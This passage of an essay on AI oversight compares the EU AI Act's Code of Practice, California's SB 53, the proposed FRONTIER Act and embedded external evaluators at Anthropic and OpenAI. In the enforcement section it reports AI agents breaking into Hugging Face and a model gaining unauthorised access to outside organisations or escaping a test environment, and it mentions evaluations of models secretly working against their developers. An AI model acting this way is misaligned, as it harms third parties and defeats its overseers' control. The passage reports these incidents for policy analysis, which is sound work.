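| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
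| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene independent directors to check that the company is complying | Little, and the companies only "aim to" do this by the deadline |

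Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. General Motors also brought in a respected outside body to study leaded petrol, and the arrangement failed partly because the company could veto the results. An auditor who reports only to the board might still improve a company's conduct, but the public would have to trust that it had.

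The risks that Mascellino lists under the first layer are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems by themselves. The account does not mention jobs, mental health, elections or discrimination, though even the vague 2023 pledges named bias and discrimination. The word "including" introduces the list, so a company could choose to monitor other effects, and its auditor could then check that monitoring too. But a company could apparently meet every deadline in the accord without assessing any effect on society apart from threats to public safety.

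Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

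## Legal duties and outside inspection of AI developers

When a law requires an assessment, officials can fine a company that skips it and, in some places, order the company to withdraw the model. A legal duty also means that someone outside the company decides which effects it must study. How much the public learns still depends on who does the study, who pays them and what they may publish.

### The EU's Code of Practice

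The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act gives few details of how to carry out an assessment, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to show compliance some other way.

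One of the risks in the Code is harmful manipulation. This means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A developer would deal with it roughly as follows (the figures are invented):

1. It lists the serious risks that its model could create. Manipulation has to be on the list.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a foreign government might run thousands of fake accounts that hold friendly conversations with undecided voters before an election.
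3. It measures the risk. It might ask 4,000 volunteers to discuss a policy with either the model or a trained campaigner, and find that the model shifts support by 3 percentage points and the campaigners by 5. If 100,000 voters talked to the fake accounts and the effect lasted until polling day, the model would change about 3,000 votes.
4. It brings in qualified independent evaluators to run their own tests. It may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.
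5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using limits it has already set. It leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss what a model is able to do. If the limit is the campaigners' 5 points and the margin is 1.5, a model that scores 3 passes and one that scores 4 fails. After a failure the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.
6. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model. In some cases it may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

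The developer chooses its own limit, so a lenient company could pick one its models will never reach. The AI Office can object, but it does not approve models in advance as a medicines regulator approves drugs. The Code still changes what some companies have to assess. OpenAI had recently dropped persuasion from its own safety framework, but by signing the Code it agreed to assess manipulation.

### Four required risks and a longer list

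Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, which are most of the subjects missing from companies' voluntary pledges.

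A developer must put one of these wider risks through the full process only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. A company could argue that emotional dependence isn't specific to advanced models, because people also grew attached to older and weaker chatbots. It could add that a chatbot's warmth is not manipulation if nobody was trying to change what users believe. The AI Office might answer that a more capable model holds longer and more personal conversations. Even so, a signatory could try to use these arguments to avoid assessing emotional dependence, the main effect that GPT-4o's release tests missed.

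### Enforcement since August 2026

The first signatories, in summer 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act.

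Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests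 covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

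The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase better describes a planned trial outside the laboratory than an accident. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not punish a company for losing control of a dangerous model before putting it on the market.

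### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

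Most effects on society fail this test even when they are large. If a chatbot caused one extra suicide a week, 52 people would die in a year, but no single incident would kill more than one. The harm from leaded petrol would not count either, because each child lost a few IQ points over many years. Unemployment would also not count, because a lost job is not damaged property.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares the EU's rules with six state bills and finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The difference is partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, and its sponsor then wrote SB 53, which mostly requires things that leading companies already did. Courts can also apply a narrow definition more easily than a broad one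 such as "risks to society as a whole".

In July 2025, California's legislators amended a bill to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, but they removed the requirement before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one. New York's law on frontier models also lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires audits.

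### Testing for the US government

The Trump administration had opposed state rules on AI, but Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws made it reconsider. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of an order that would allow models with security implications to be released only "after they've been proven safe". President Trump signed a much weaker order in June 2026, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

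The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. It looks at what a model can do and what this means for national security. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can hack a bank, but not how it affects the people who use it. OpenAI and MIT's trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects ran for four weeks, not including the time needed to analyse the answers.

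Officials can also apply pressure outside the framework. On 12 June the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so nobody outside can check how it works. A company that must satisfy unpublished conditions has good reason to please the officials, and the public can't tell whether the officials are asking for safety or for something else.

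### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would replace this arrangement with published duties. It copies California's threshold almost word for word, so it too leaves out most effects on society. It goes further than SB 53 on inspection and separates two questions an outsider might ask.

A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The company could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings.

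The bill would also require an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate, because an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a very weak framework. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and each would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Each would report at least every six months to the department and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit the report first. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

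If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company, even if the company was already withholding the model from customers. The inspectors could not stop any of these activities themselves.

Fines would be up to $1 million a day for each violation. The smallest company in the top group earns about $4.6 million a day, so a single maximum fine would take more than a fifth of its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $137 million a day. The same fine would take less than 1% of that, and the company might treat it as a cost of doing business.

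### Paperwork and small firms

Companies could satisfy many of these rules by writing documents and changing nothing else. Under SB 53, a developer could describe a danger accurately and go ahead anyway, as US agencies can with environmental impact statements. The EU Code is stricter as written, because a signatory must not go ahead if it has judged a risk unacceptable. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter still, because an outsider would judge the risk.

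Documents can have some effect even without a veto. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, and it could not knowingly make false statements in its reports on new models. This would make it harder for a company to quietly drop a future promise to pause.

Smaller companies complain that they can't afford the lawyers and testers that large ones can. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by setting high thresholds for computing power. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. A model of 400 billion parameters needs 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the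 EU's threshold but well under the 10²⁶ in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

No very small start-up will train a model that large, so the objection has little force against these laws. A different problem is that the thresholds let a small company build a companion app for teenagers on another company's model without owing an assessment under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

### Evaluators inside the company

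In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

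Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to be involved early. Evaluators used to receive the finished model shortly before its release, which was too late to catch problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, which evaluators can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack supports the argument.

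Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR has six people on site, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

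Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because OpenAI gives each evaluator only what it needs for a particular project.

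The evaluations announced so far cover weapons, alignment, safeguards and the speed of AI research. No evaluator has yet worked inside an AI company to study how its chatbot affects lonely users, or whether its customers have stopped hiring graduates. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's usage data could study these questions unusually well.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture was already the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source of funding exists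 yet.

METR does not take cash from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for research. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges traces part of METR's recent funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor, so Anthropic can ask it to leave.

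Gyges wrote this before METR's team had published anything from inside Anthropic, and some of it is exaggerated. But even an honest evaluator can be reluctant to upset friends or a company that controls the evaluator's access. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the terms of an audit matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 plants. The researchers assigned randomly chosen auditors to a random selection of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

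The FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations but still let each developer choose and hire its own. Anthropic's proposed law is closer to the Gujarat experiment on this point. The Decoder reports that it would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. According to the same article, it would also require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, a condition Accenture might not meet.

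### What they may publish

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company's older contracts were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, much as Ethyl could veto the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded petrol. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up the veto under the new terms but can still black out confidential information.

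METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement on an important point counts against the idea that METR will say whatever its host wants. However, the review came out nearly four months after the date it assessed.

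METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of outside inspection. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger justification than most trade secrets have, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help cause the danger that METR was assessing. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

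OpenAI's terms with Apollo are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

METR currently has nobody to appeal to in disputes about secrecy. A government could settle them by reading the unredacted version itself. The FRONTIER Act would allow this and let officials review any redaction that looked too broad.

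| Arrangement | Who inspects | What the public gets | Who outside the company can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office and independent evaluators | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk | The Commission |
| SB 53 | Nobody has to | Framework, and a report on each new model | Nobody under this law |
| US testing framework | Government testers | Unknown, as the terms are secret | Nobody formally, though officials have used export controls |
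| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed verification organisations | Redacted reports | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Conclusions, and evidence that Anthropic has cleared | Nobody |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six Apollo staff | Two reports, with similar limits | Nobody |

### "Authoritarian states" and the case for building at all

An inspector can make a dangerous project safer, but only after somebody has decided to go ahead with it. Amodei supports going ahead with AI partly for its benefits, above all in medicine, and partly because he thinks other people would build it anyway. In his November essay, he rejects a halt to AI development because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government with far better AI than anyone else might be able to dominate other countries and watch its own citizens without limit.

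Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that September and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that several Anthropic employees supported him. One of them, the safety lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If the people who build the first superintelligent system can't control it, it makes little difference which country they live in. The fear of being second also gives every competitor, including the Chinese government, the same reason to hurry, and that government could make Amodei's argument about the United States.

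Suppose a hurried project has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and an unhurried one has a 5 per cent chance. If two countries race, the risk is 20 per cent whoever wins. If one gives up, the other can take its time and the risk falls to 5 per cent, but the country that gave up may have to live under the other's power. If both slow down and can check on each other, the risk is also 5 per cent and neither dominates. On these numbers, Amodei has a good argument against giving up alone, but not against an agreement to slow down.

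Amodei accepts much of this. His plan includes talks with China, and he wants developers to go more slowly in the meantime. People still disagree about whether a company helps to bring about such an agreement by staying at the front. Amodei thinks it does, because the leader can set standards that others copy. But each new model also shows rival governments what they are missing, which could make them less willing to stop.

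Nearly all the physicists at Los Alamos kept working after the German threat had ended. A company that builds a technology because of a rival should therefore say in advance what evidence about that rival would change its mind. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he has not said how far behind China would have to be for Anthropic to stop worrying about coming second.
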